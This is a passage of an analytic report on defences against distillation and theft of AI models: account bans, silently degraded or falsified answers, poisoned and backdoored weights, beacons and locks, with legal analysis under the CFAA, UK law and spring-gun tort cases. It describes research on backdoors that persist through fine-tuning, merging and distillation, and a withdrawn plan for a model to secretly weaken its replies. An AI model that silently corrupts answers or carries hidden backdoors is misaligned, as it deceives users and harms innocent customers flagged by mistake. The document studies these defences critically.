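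Most of the responses that developers describe publicly work by blocking access. OpenAI banned or restricted accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and closed the route that let one user replay another's encrypted reasoning. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, simulated attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. The company also found that student models trained on its models' exact reasoning generally did better on hacking tests than those that saw only summaries. Developers can therefore protect something valuable by hiding the reasoning, without having to falsify it.

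Anthropic has taken a similar approach. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company limits how reasoning can move between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. Persistent offenders face bans, usage caps and bills for blocked queries. Distillers can tell when these measures are used against them, and so can customers whom the company has mistaken for distillers.

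Anthropic tried a silent measure for a related purpose in June 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the safety document for its Claude Fable 5 model. The company would reduce Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Nobody outside the company could have known whether they were affected. The same passage contrasted this with the company's safeguards against distillation, which users could see. Researchers objected loudly, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to protect its maker's goals.

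### The September 2026 advisory

The US government has recommended the silent approach. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China has rejected such accusations, and Moonshot has denied that distillation produced its Kimi K3 model.

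The advisory asks American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts and share what they learn with one another. It also asks them to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", even if the attempts are unconfirmed, to make the campaigns less worthwhile.

The detailed measures are milder than that phrase implies, at least to begin with. For suspected campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a provider can:

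- vary its responses or make their style inconsistent
- limit the depth of the reasoning
- reach correct information by different reasoning paths
- send the account to a weaker model without telling the operator

A customer who gets this treatment by mistake receives worse service, but mostly true answers. Once the provider has confirmed the distillation, it can alter responses without notice, possibly making them false. The agencies also suggest adding controlled noise to outputs, and acknowledge that stronger noise makes a model less accurate and useful.

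One recommendation concerning third parties is that providers should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour, since otherwise the researchers might publish measurements of a model that no ordinary customer uses. This protects evaluators whom the provider knows, but a doctoral student testing a model through a personal account would probably not be told.

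The advisory also gives a reason to doubt that altered answers will work well against the companies it names. They use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", and software that reroutes their requests when a provider blocks one route. A distiller of this kind notices when the answers get worse and goes elsewhere. Silent degradation may therefore do the most lasting harm to users flagged by mistake, such as small businesses that do not test the answers they receive.

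### How wrong answers reach other people

Falsified answers reach third parties most quickly when they are relayed directly, without first being used to train a model. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Those customers had asked Kimi a question and got an answer written by Claude. If Anthropic had been falsifying its answers to those accounts, the false answers would have gone straight to people who did not know they were using Claude. One of the relayed requests was linked to the Chinese military and concerned surveillance camera footage, and an altered answer could have affected the people filmed.

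Customers of the proxy services are in a similar position. Some know they are breaking the rules and others have merely found a cheap chatbot, but the provider sees the same fraudulent account in both cases.

Poison that gets into a student model lasts longer, particularly if the developer publishes that model. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anybody can download them. The agencies say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Any effect such data had on a model would reach everyone who downloaded the model, wherever they were.

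The damage could then reach companies in the developer's own country. The agencies say that Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. Thinking Machines, an American company, used a later model in that family, Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Nobody has suggested that OpenAI poisoned anything. But if it had, the effects could have passed through two Chinese models into an American competitor's product, even though nobody along the way had broken into anything.

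Distillers also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. This lets them avoid degraded answers, because the provider had no reason to degrade those conversations. But if a provider mistakes a customer for a distiller and degrades their answers, the sale of that customer's logs can pass the harm on to others.

### Whether hidden behaviour survives

People usually fine-tune a stolen or published model, merge it with other models or use it to train a new one, and any of these steps might remove the poison.

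Fine-tuning often does not remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues put their backdoored models through standard safety training, including further training on good examples and training against inputs that brought out the bad behaviour. The backdoor persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Training against bad behaviour sometimes backfired, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and so hid the behaviour better. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that when only 0.1% of the text a model first learned from was poisoned, three of four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect after the usual later training.

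By contrast, attackers could usually undo tamper-resistant training within a few hundred steps. The difference is probably that someone removing a block trains directly on the blocked subject, so every step works against the block. A backdoor that is never triggered during fine-tuning causes no errors for the training to correct, so an innocent company that adapts a poisoned model to its own work could easily leave the backdoor in place.

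Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, found that merging a backdoored model with others of the same kind cut the backdoor's success rate by about 75% on average. Those backdoors were not designed to survive merging. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) designed one that survived even when only one of the merged models was poisoned.

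Distillation may also fail to pass on the poison, because a student model that learns only from ordinary answers may never be trained on the trigger. But Ge, Wang and colleagues (*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, 2021) built backdoors that do pass to the student, by simulating distillation on a stand-in student while they planted the backdoor.

A model can pass traits to another model trained on its outputs, even if no one intends it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model's rate of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to about 60%, although the lists never mentioned animals. Harmful behaviour also spread this way. A developer who trains a model on another model's outputs could therefore inspect all the data and find nothing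 wrong. The effect largely disappeared when the two were built on different base models, so it is more likely to occur between a stolen model and a modified copy of it than between Claude and a Chinese company's own model.

These results mean that an owner can probably make poison last, but has no reliable way to make it fade to protect innocent users later on.

### How many flagged customers are innocent

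Even with an accurate detector, whether it is safe to alter answers only for suspects depends on how rare distillers are. In an invented example, a company has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to distillers. Its detector catches 99% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest customers, so it flags 99 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers.

The detector flags 99 of the 100 distillers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 accounts, which is about 1,000 honest customers. Although the detector is very good, about 91% of the roughly 1,099 flagged accounts are innocent, because there are so many more honest customers than distillers.

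The result changes a great deal with the number of distillers:

| Distillers among 1,000,000 accounts (invented) | Distillers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | about 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 9% |

Real campaigns use thousands of accounts, so a large provider under heavy attack may be closer to the bottom of the table than the top. But even in the last row, the list includes nearly a thousand honest customers.

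The 0.1% is close to a real figure. Anthropic puts its system's false positive rate at less than 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but the article does not specify whether that is per account or per request. If a detector wrongly flags one honest request in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 requests has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. That is tolerable if the company only blocks the flagged request, but it would be terrible if a single flag were enough to degrade answers across the whole account.

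A second check helps if it uses different evidence from the first. Suppose a reviewer examined every flagged account in the first example and made mistakes at the same rates as the detector, but independently of it. About 98 distillers and one honest customer would remain flagged. In practice, the reviewer and the detector would tend to make the same mistakes. The agencies' warning signs include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. A small company that runs a large job overnight in its first week shows both signs, and would look just as suspicious to a reviewer.

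The effect on the thousand innocent customers depends on how the company responds. A customer who loses an account can complain, and the company can check and restore it. OpenAI faced a similar problem with hacking, where security professionals doing ordinary work can look like attackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending their requests to an older model, notifying them in its coding tool when this happens, and giving them a way to regain access. A customer who silently gets worse answers doesn't know to complain, so the company never learns of its mistake and cannot measure how often this happens.

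## Checking a defence against computer crime law

Whether an active defence breaks computer crime law depends largely on which machine it acts on and whether the person who controls that machine agreed to it. A developer can do almost anything on its own servers, because it can authorise its own actions there. On anyone else's computer it needs that person's permission, and the fact that a thief put the stolen file there makes little difference. No statute states this rule explicitly, but it gives the right answer for most defences. The difficult cases are defences that the developer installs on its own servers but that take effect on someone else's computer.

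### The two main American offences

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Most of its offences involve accessing a computer without authorisation (Raysman, 2013, *Transmission Claims Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*). Two of these offences matter most for active defences.

Paragraph (a)(2) makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, or to go beyond the access one has, and so obtain information from a "protected computer". The U.S. Code defines this term to include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including one abroad that affects American commerce. In practice, this covers nearly everything connected to the internet. The offence requires no damage, so a developer who logs into a suspect's server, looks for its own weights and leaves everything untouched has probably committed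 it. The maximum sentence is normally one year in prison, but rises to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000.

Paragraph (a)(5)(A) deals with damage, and the offender need not access anything. The prosecution has to prove that the defendant:

1. knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command
2. by doing so caused damage to a protected computer
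3. intended the damage
4. had no authorisation to cause it

Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. It doesn't have to be physical. Wiping a disk counts, and so does making someone's files impossible to open.

The intent requirement protects developers who make mistakes. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union flooded a house builder with so many phone calls and e-mails that its staff could not use their e-mail properly. The federal appeals court treated this as a damaging transmission, and took intent to mean a conscious purpose of causing damage. A developer who writes a disk-wiping routine has that purpose, but one whose model lock crashes a customer's server because of a bug does not.

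Authorisation has to come from whoever is responsible for the damaged computer. A developer that expected to hit only the thief's machine still lacks authorisation, because the thief did not authorise the damage either. The statute has an exception for lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but none for a private victim defending or recovering property. An August 2026 memorandum on private cyber operations is relevant to what companies may do alongside the government, but it cannot amend the statute.

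The sentence for a damaging transmission depends on its consequences:

- up to one year if it does none of the harms in the next item
- up to ten years if it causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year, affects or could affect someone's medical care, injures anyone, threatens public health or safety, damages certain government computers, or damages ten or more computers in a year
- up to 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury
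- up to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes death

Recklessness is enough for the last two if the damage itself was intentional. So a developer who intends only to wipe a disk, but knows that stolen models sometimes run on hijacked hospital servers, risks a far longer sentence than the thief would get for reading the file.

### Who can sue under the same statute

Anyone who suffers damage or loss because of a violation can sue the violator for compensation or for a court order to stop the violation. The case must involve one of the harms in the ten-year list other than damage to ten computers. If the only qualifying harm is the $5,000 loss, the court can award only economic damages.

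A machine owner could easily show $5,000 in losses. "Loss" includes the cost of responding to the incident, assessing the damage and restoring the system, and revenue lost while the service was down. A medical school that hires a security firm for a week to find out why a server erased itself has probably spent more than that. A hospital would not need to prove any sum if the defence could have affected a patient's treatment.

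The other third parties have a weaker claim. Someone who relied on a wrong answer from a stolen chatbot has to show that the developer committed one of the offences, and a wrong answer may not count as damage to a computer. An injured patient would usually do better with a tort claim.

Congress also barred suits under the CFAA for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. If a developer's lock fails by accident, this protects the developer from suits under the CFAA but not under other laws. The protection does not apply if the software worked as designed.

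### Disabling code that sellers hid in their products

Courts have mostly considered defensive code in disputes between sellers and customers over "time bombs", which stop a program or machine on a set date. Sellers use time bombs to stop people from using something they have not paid for, which is much the same reason a developer would use a model lock.

In *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg* (1996), a Californian company had sold a Texas clinic a system for enhancing medical scans. The clinic cancelled the purchase and demanded a refund. The seller proposed a new licence and warned that it would otherwise disable the software on 31 January 1996. It then sent what looked like a routine update disk, with a time bomb hidden on it. The clinic found the code in time, won an extension and sued. The clinic's staff had loaded the disk themselves, so the seller had not broken in, but the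 federal court in California held that sending disabling code on a disk could be a transmission under the CFAA if the seller intended harm. *The Danger With Time Bombs* (Grosdidier, 2011) reports that the court refused to dismiss the claim and ordered the seller not to withhold the disks that reset the clock.

The court in *Gomar Manufacturing v. Novelli* (1998) went further. The buyer of a computer-controlled laminating machine alleged that the seller had installed a software time bomb before delivery, which went off when the two fell out over payment. The court found no general exemption for disabling code in commercial dealings, "even to prevent unauthorized use". This makes it harder for a developer to argue that it was only protecting its property.

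A seller can avoid the problem by getting the customer's agreement. Grosdidier, a lawyer who represents businesses in software disputes, advises that a licence can lawfully permit disabling code and should specify when the code will take effect. The agreement has to cover what the code actually does, and a clause that lets the developer suspend the model does not obviously let it lock up the customer's own records.

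The later case *Kalow & Springnut v. Commence* (2008) concerned intent. A law firm's software stopped working because of an alleged time bomb, and the firm paid more than $15,000 for an upgrade. internetcases' *CFAA requires intent to cause harm, not merely intent to transmit* explains that the court dismissed the claim because the firm had alleged only that the seller meant to send the code, but allowed the firm to try again. Grosdidier reports that the firm's claim later survived because it alleged that the seller had planted the time bomb to force an upgrade.

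In the other case, an employee decided to leave a property company and set up on his own. Before returning his work laptop, he loaded a program that permanently erased its files. Posner (2006), writing for a federal appeals court in *International Airport Centers, L.L.C. v. Citrin*, reinstated the company's suit. He found that it made no difference whether the program came over the internet or from a disk, because either way it passed electronically into the computer. But he thought it might stretch the statute too far to treat every press of a delete key as a transmission.

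### Whether an owner transmits what a thief copies

In all of these cases the defendant delivered or loaded the code, whereas the owner of a stolen model does neither. If the owner hides a disk-wiping routine in a model file and a thief copies the file, the owner clearly intended damage and had no authorisation for it. The only element in doubt is whether the owner "knowingly causes the transmission". No American court appears to have decided this.

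The nearest precedent is a case about faulty floppy disk drives. NEC of Japan designed a chip to control the drives, and in 1985 it accused Toshiba of illegally copying the design. They settled a year later, with Toshiba paying an 8% royalty. In December 1986 NEC discovered that code in the chip could corrupt data without warning. It told customers and fixed the fault in its next version, but Toshiba's computers still contained the old code. Owners of Toshiba laptops sued Toshiba and NEC's American subsidiary. The subsidiary asked the court to drop it from the case, arguing that it had no connection with Toshiba's computers.

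Heartfield (1999), in *Shaw v. Toshiba America Information Systems, Inc*, let the computer crime claims go ahead. The judge held that "transmission" under the law included designing, making and selling chips with faulty code, not only hacking. NEC's subsidiary remained a defendant, although it had not supplied Toshiba with designs or tested its chips. It could reasonably have anticipated that the code would spread through the products its parent had accused Toshiba of copying. An intervening act, even a criminal one, protects a defendant only if the defendant could not have anticipated it.

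A developer who hides destructive code in its weights can anticipate theft, since theft is the reason for the code. A broad reading of *Shaw* would make the developer responsible for the thief's copying.

There are good reasons not to read the Toshiba ruling so broadly. It is a trial judge's refusal to end a case early, so other courts need not follow it. Judge Heartfield relied heavily on the royalties NEC was collecting on Toshiba's chips, which made Toshiba more like a licensee than a thief. The test of what a defendant could have anticipated came from a negligence case, but this part of the CFAA requires the defendant to cause the transmission *knowingly*, and a person can foresee a burglary without knowing that one will happen. Courts are also supposed to resolve real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

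A prosecutor would reply that the developer's intention was conditional, since it wanted the code to reach another machine and destroy data there if anybody stole the file. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who would have killed the driver only if the driver resisted still had the intent to kill that the carjacking statute required. But *Holloway* was about intent to harm, which is not in doubt here, and does not establish that a developer causes copying that it spends a great deal of money trying to prevent.

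The answer therefore depends largely on whether the developer wanted the file to leave:

- **A genuine model with destructive code inside.** The developer hopes that nobody will ever copy the file. It has a respectable argument that the thief alone caused the transmission, though a cautious lawyer would not rely on it.
- **A decoy with destructive code inside.** The developer put the file there for a thief to take. This is much closer to posting a disk to a customer who does not know what is on it, and a court would probably call it a transmission.
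- **A command sent after the theft.** If the stolen copy contacts the developer's server and the server replies with an instruction to erase the disk, the developer has plainly transmitted a command, and the earlier argument about the thief's copying no longer helps.

Automation does not change the third case. A developer who programs its server to send the instruction to every unlicensed copy causes each transmission just as a person typing the command would.

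### What counts as a defensive measure

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) is the only federal statute that expressly permits private companies to operate defences. A company may operate a "defensive measure" on its own information system to protect its rights or property, or on another organisation's system with that organisation's written consent. The permission applies notwithstanding any other law. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) calls this wording critical because it lets organisations share cybersecurity information with one another and with the government without fear of crippling litigation.

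A defensive measure is any action, device, procedure or technique, applied to an information system or the information on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or weakness. Most active defences would fit that description, but Congress added an exclusion, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6*. A measure does not qualify if it does any of the following to a system, or to information on a system, that belongs to someone who has not consented:

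- destroys it
- renders it unusable
- provides unauthorised access to it
- substantially harms it

The word "substantially" applies only to the last of these. A measure that slightly slows a stranger's computer might still qualify, but one that secretly opens a way into it does not, even if it causes no harm.

A measure outside the definition loses the Act's protection, but the exclusion does not make it a crime. Its legality then depends on the CFAA and other laws. The exclusion makes little difference to a disk-wiping routine, which falls outside the definition and also violates the CFAA. It also makes little difference to a model lock. Someone could argue that a lock "renders unusable" the weights on the thief's server, but encryption does the same, and neither violates the CFAA.

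The definition is harder to apply when a developer wants to delete only its own stolen weights. The most natural reading is that the *system* must belong to the developer or to someone who consents, and here it belongs to the thief or to a third party such as a hospital. The developer might argue that it is destroying only its own information, since it still owns the weights. But it would also have to get into the machine first, which is unauthorised access whoever owns the file.

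The 2015 Act also fits distillation badly, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer's terms of service or licence. Distillers who open thousands of accounts under false names do much more than that, but a single customer who collects training data through an ordinary account may only be breaching those terms. A developer who degrades that customer's answers therefore cannot be sure that the Act applies, although altering its own output on its own servers raises few problems under the CFAA.

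### The 2015 Act's expiry date

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, and Congress revived it both times. The February extension ran to 30 September 2026 and changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026).

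Congress then included another extension in a temporary funding bill, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported when the House passed it. President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to The Straits Times' *Trump signs Bill to avert government shutdown before mid-term elections* (2026), and the 2015 Act now expires on 11 December 2026.

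As of 5 December, Congress had not settled what happens after that. Section 1706 of the defence policy bill that the House has passed would extend the Act through 2035. The Senate voted 50–46 in July in favour of starting work on its own version, but that was too few votes to proceed (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a combined bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. He was still negotiating over it, and some Democrats want it to cut off money for the war with Iran (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

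The alternative is another short extension. The White House budget office has asked for temporary funding through 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Congress would have to include the 2015 Act in the funding bill, as it did in September. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has held up a longer renewal over free speech concerns.

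If the 2015 Act lapses, it will still protect what companies did under it beforehand, but not what they do afterwards. Most defences that stay on the developer's own network would remain lawful, because the developer can authorise them itself. Information sharing would suffer more, because the Act protects companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about threats, and American agencies have asked AI companies to tell one another about suspected distillers. A security lead should not approve a defence that is lawful only because of the Act, since it may lapse within a week.

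### British and European law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has the same basic structure but is stricter in places. Section 1 makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access to any program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer, block access to data or make data unreliable, and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that cause serious damage to human welfare or national security, and carries up to life in prison.

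Section 3 differs from the American offence in two ways that matter for stolen weights. Recklessness is enough, so the prosecution need not prove that the developer wanted to impair the machine. And doing an act includes *causing* an act to be done, which makes it easier to hold the developer responsible for code that runs after a thief has copied it. The developer must still have known that the act was unauthorised, but it could argue that it wrote the code on its own computer, with its own permission, and did nothing after that. An English court might or might not accept that argument, and a developer who kept the code in a decoy would be in a worse position.

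English law does not excuse a seller who disables software to enforce a debt. In 1993 magistrates in Scunthorpe convicted a software developer under section 3 for using hidden code to lock a client out of a program during a payment dispute. The decision binds no other court, but its facts closely resemble those of the American time bomb cases.

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, obliges its members to criminalise illegal access, interference with data and interference with systems. The United States, the UK and most EU countries belong to it, and China does not. These offences apply only to conduct "without right". According to the convention's official commentary, this leaves room for a country's usual defences, including consent, self-defence and necessity. A member could therefore allow victims to hack back in some circumstances without breaking the treaty, but the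 treaty itself gives them no right to do so.

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022, which sets cybersecurity duties for important organisations, is addressed to governments and does not authorise a company to enter someone else's computer. It calls for member states to promote "active cyber protection", which its preamble describes as preventing, detecting and mitigating breaches with capabilities used both inside and outside the victim's network. But the preamble rules out offensive measures, and its examples are services such as self-checks, detection tools and the takedown of malicious sites. An earlier EU directive, on attacks against information systems, still requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access.

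Differences between countries' computer crime laws matter because nobody can predict where a stolen model will run. If a developer in California hides destructive code in a file and the code runs on a server in Frankfurt, American and German prosecutors could both investigate.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is the safest active defence under these laws because it sits on the developer's own network, the intruder comes to it, and it affects no other computer. A private company that leaves a tempting file on its server does not entrap anyone under American law, because entrapment is a defence for someone whom the government induced to commit a crime.

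Recording what the intruder does is a little more complicated because wiretap laws restrict the interception of communications. An operator can usually argue that it may record an intruder's communications with its own honeypot because it is a party to them. This argument is weaker if the intruder uses the honeypot to communicate with someone else.

A decoy AI service needs more thought than a decoy file because a criminal's customers may end up using it. Suppose a developer runs a server that looks like an unprotected model and records every question strangers send. If a reseller connects its customers to the decoy, some customers may ask about their health. The developer has not hacked them, but it is collecting their private information, which data protection law restricts in the UK and the EU. Any false answers from the decoy will also reach these customers rather than the criminals.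 A service that returns only an error message or a dull but true answer avoids misleading them, and still records which stolen passwords people used.

A honeypot also loses its legal advantage if the developer puts harmful code in the decoy model, such as a beacon, a backdoor or a wiping routine, because a thief could then carry that code outside the developer's network.

### Beacons before and after the file leaves

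A beacon that works only inside the developer's network is an alarm that uses only computers the developer owns. When an employee or intruder opens the file on a company machine, that machine contacts a company server, and the security team learns who opened the file.

When a thief opens the file on their own computer, the legal position depends on how the beacon works. The simplest beacon is a link, such as one to an image stored on the developer's server, which the thief's software requests when it opens the document. The developer learns the internet address that made the request, the time, and perhaps the type of software. The thief's machine contacted the developer's server, as a browser does when somebody visits a website, and the developer took nothing from the machine itself. This is hard to call unauthorised access, though a prosecutor might argue that the developer tricked the machine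 into sending the request.

The other kind of beacon is a program that runs when the thief opens the file. It reads the computer's name or lists its files, and sends the result back. This is much more like unauthorised access under paragraph (a)(2), because the developer has used its own code to get information from inside a stranger's computer. Reading a hospital's directory of patient files would be a serious matter even if the program changed nothing.

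Weights cannot run a program or contact anybody by themselves, so a beacon has to be put in something else, such as a document with a link or the software that comes with the model. Some older model file formats allow code to run when someone loads the file, but careful users avoid them for that reason, and a thief can open the file on a machine with no internet connection.

Beacons also fire when a customer, an auditor or a police investigator opens the file. EU privacy rules generally require consent before a company gets information from a person's device. A developer who ships beacons to customers should mention them in the contract. The address a beacon returns may belong to another of the thief's victims, so it is a reason to call that organisation or the police, not to retaliate.

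### Locks, altered answers and code that wipes disks

A model lock rarely breaks these laws when a thief triggers it, because the weights were already scrambled when they reached the thief's machine and nothing else on it changes. OML and SLIP carry even less legal risk because they need the owner's server for every answer. When the server refuses an unauthorised copy, the developer sends nothing harmful and only withholds the server's help.

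Paying customers create more legal risk than thieves do, as the time bomb cases show. The safest lock has its conditions spelled out in a written agreement with the customer, and it stops the model without blocking the customer's own data. A hospital, for example, should still be able to read the results that the model produced last month. A developer should be especially careful about using an update to add an undisclosed lock to a working model it has already delivered, because the seller in *North Texas* did very nearly the same thing.

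The law is less clear about poisoned weights and altered answers. The copy is faulty from the start, so the developer has not impaired a program that used to work. But if the copy writes wrong doses into a clinic's records, those records lose their integrity, and the owners in *Shaw* complained of corrupted data. British law fits this harm even better because it refers to the reliability of data. The developer would argue that it meant to spoil the thief's product and had no conscious purpose of corrupting a clinic's files. This argument is stronger when the altered answers are vague than when they are confidently wrong.

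Giving false answers to a suspected distiller has the advantage that the developer acts on its own server, and the distiller asked for the answers. A prosecutor would have to treat the distiller's student model as the damaged program, and it is hard to imagine American prosecutors trying this after American agencies recommended the defence. But the agencies' advice does not bind a civil court or a foreign prosecutor.

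Code that wipes the host fails on almost every point, because it acts on someone else's machine and deliberately destroys data that the developer does not own. The developer's only substantial argument under American or English law is that the thief caused the code to reach that machine and run there.

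## Telling a deterrent from a trap

A defence that breaks no computer crime law can still make the developer liable in tort. An owner may protect property with something that could hurt an intruder, such as spikes on a railing, but usually has to compensate a person who walks into a trap. Judges worked out the difference mostly in cases about spring guns, which fire when someone walks into a wire attached to the trigger. Destructive code hidden in a stolen model works in much the same way, because the owner sets it up beforehand and is somewhere else when it goes off.

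### Spring guns with and without a warning

English landowners began using man-traps and spring guns in the late eighteenth century, mainly against poachers. According to the North Herts Museum, the victims sometimes included the landowners and their staff.

In 1820 the Court of King's Bench decided in *Ilott v Wilkes* whether a landowner was liable for such an injury. Ilott had gone into a wood to gather nuts. He knew that the owner kept nine or ten spring guns there, but he could not see where they were. He trod on a wire, and one of the guns wounded him severely.

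Ilott lost, although the judges agreed that the owner could not have shot him in person for gathering nuts. Mr Justice Holroyd reasoned that Ilott had fired the gun himself because he knew about the guns. Mr Justice Best thought that an owner who could not be present needed severe measures. He also worried that gentlemen who could not protect their game would leave the countryside, and that their poor neighbours would lose their "protection and kind offices".

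Best reached the opposite result in *Bird v Holbrook* (1828). Holbrook grew tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his home. After thieves took flowers and roots worth £20, he set up a spring gun. He refused to put up a notice because he thought he would catch nobody if he did. Bird went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun shot him above the knee.

Best, by then a chief justice, saw the missing notice as the main difference between the cases. He reasoned that an owner who hides a gun and tells nobody wants to hurt people, since an owner who wanted to keep them out would warn them. His colleague Mr Justice Burrough reasoned more simply that Holbrook could not even have arrested Bird, who was only a trespasser, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

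Best's reason would let a developer make almost any defence lawful by announcing it. Under Burrough's reason, an announcement would not help if the developer could not lawfully do the same thing by hand. Burrough's reason also implies that Ilott should have won.

Parliament had already acted by the time the court decided Bird's case. After a public outcry over *Ilott*, an 1827 Act made it a crime to set a spring gun, man-trap or similar device with intent to kill or seriously injure a trespasser or anyone else. The Act exempted devices that protected a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise. Parliament re-enacted the offence in 1861, and it is still part of English law.

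The Act did not cover devices that only frightened people. In *Wootton v Dawkins* (1857), a man walked into a wire and set off a loud explosion, which knocked him down and slightly injured his face and eyes. He could not recover under the Act because there was no evidence that the device could kill or seriously injure someone.

### Bait and poison

In *Townsend v Wathen* (1808), a landowner baited traps in his wood with strong-smelling meat, close enough to a neighbour's property and the road for dogs there to smell it. The neighbour's dogs were caught, and the landowner had to pay damages. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, saw no real difference between luring a dog into a trap by its instincts and putting it there by hand.

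The Supreme Court of Connecticut considered the use of poison in *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840). Patterson's hens kept wandering onto Johnson's land. Johnson warned Patterson that he would put out poison, then scattered poisoned meal and killed ten hens and chickens. The judges thought he had given sufficient warning, but held that this did not excuse the poisoning, and so rejected *Ilott v Wilkes*.

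They made several arguments against the English decision:

- A trespasser who knows about a gun hopes to avoid it. Only the owner intends it to go off.
- If an owner announced that he would stand in his hundred-acre field and shoot anyone who entered, nobody would think the announcement made the shooting lawful. Leaving a gun there to do it is no better.
- If ignoring a warning amounted to consent, the state could punish every offence with death, since anyone can avoid punishment by obeying the law.
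- Nobody with any judgment stands between the device and its victim, so "the malignant poacher and the poor insane wanderer" run the same risk.

The court also said that Johnson had other remedies, and that suing Patterson would probably have kept the hens away. The judges did not share Best's concern about country gentlemen, because they saw no danger that the great landowners of Connecticut would leave.

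In *State v. Moore* (1863), the same court held that merely setting a spring gun on one's own land was not unlawful, but that the owner might have to answer for any injuries. English law also became stricter on poison in 1864, when a statute prohibited leaving poisoned flesh on enclosed land, the offence at issue in *Daniel v Janes* (reported by ICLR).

*Johnson* is the old case closest to poisoned weights. The owner altered something on his own property so that whoever took it would suffer. He gave proper warning and only property was lost, but he still had to pay.

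### Barbed wire and a shotgun

In *Quigley v. Clough* (1899), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a householder on a street corner had put a barbed wire fence across his grass because a plain wire fence had not stopped people from cutting across it. One night a passer-by strayed off the street by mistake, walked into the barbed wire and was hurt. He argued that barbed wire was like a spring gun.

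Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes disagreed. Hundreds of people put up barbed wire without wanting to hurt anybody, and its use showed only that the owner wanted to make the line harder to cross. Changing from plain wire to barbed wire confirmed this, since both fences had the same purpose. Holmes also contrasted the fence with a vicious stag in an earlier case, which had attacked the trespasser. The fence was inert and could hurt only a person who came up against it.

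The injured man was not a thief, or even a deliberate trespasser, so an owner who uses an ordinary protective device may sometimes hurt an innocent person without being liable.

The best-known American case on traps is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). The Brineys owned an old farmhouse that had stood empty for about ten years. People kept breaking in, although the couple had boarded it up and posted "No Trespassing" signs. In 1967 Edward Briney tied a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. He first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it towards the legs at his wife's suggestion. Nobody could see the gun from outside, and no sign mentioned it.

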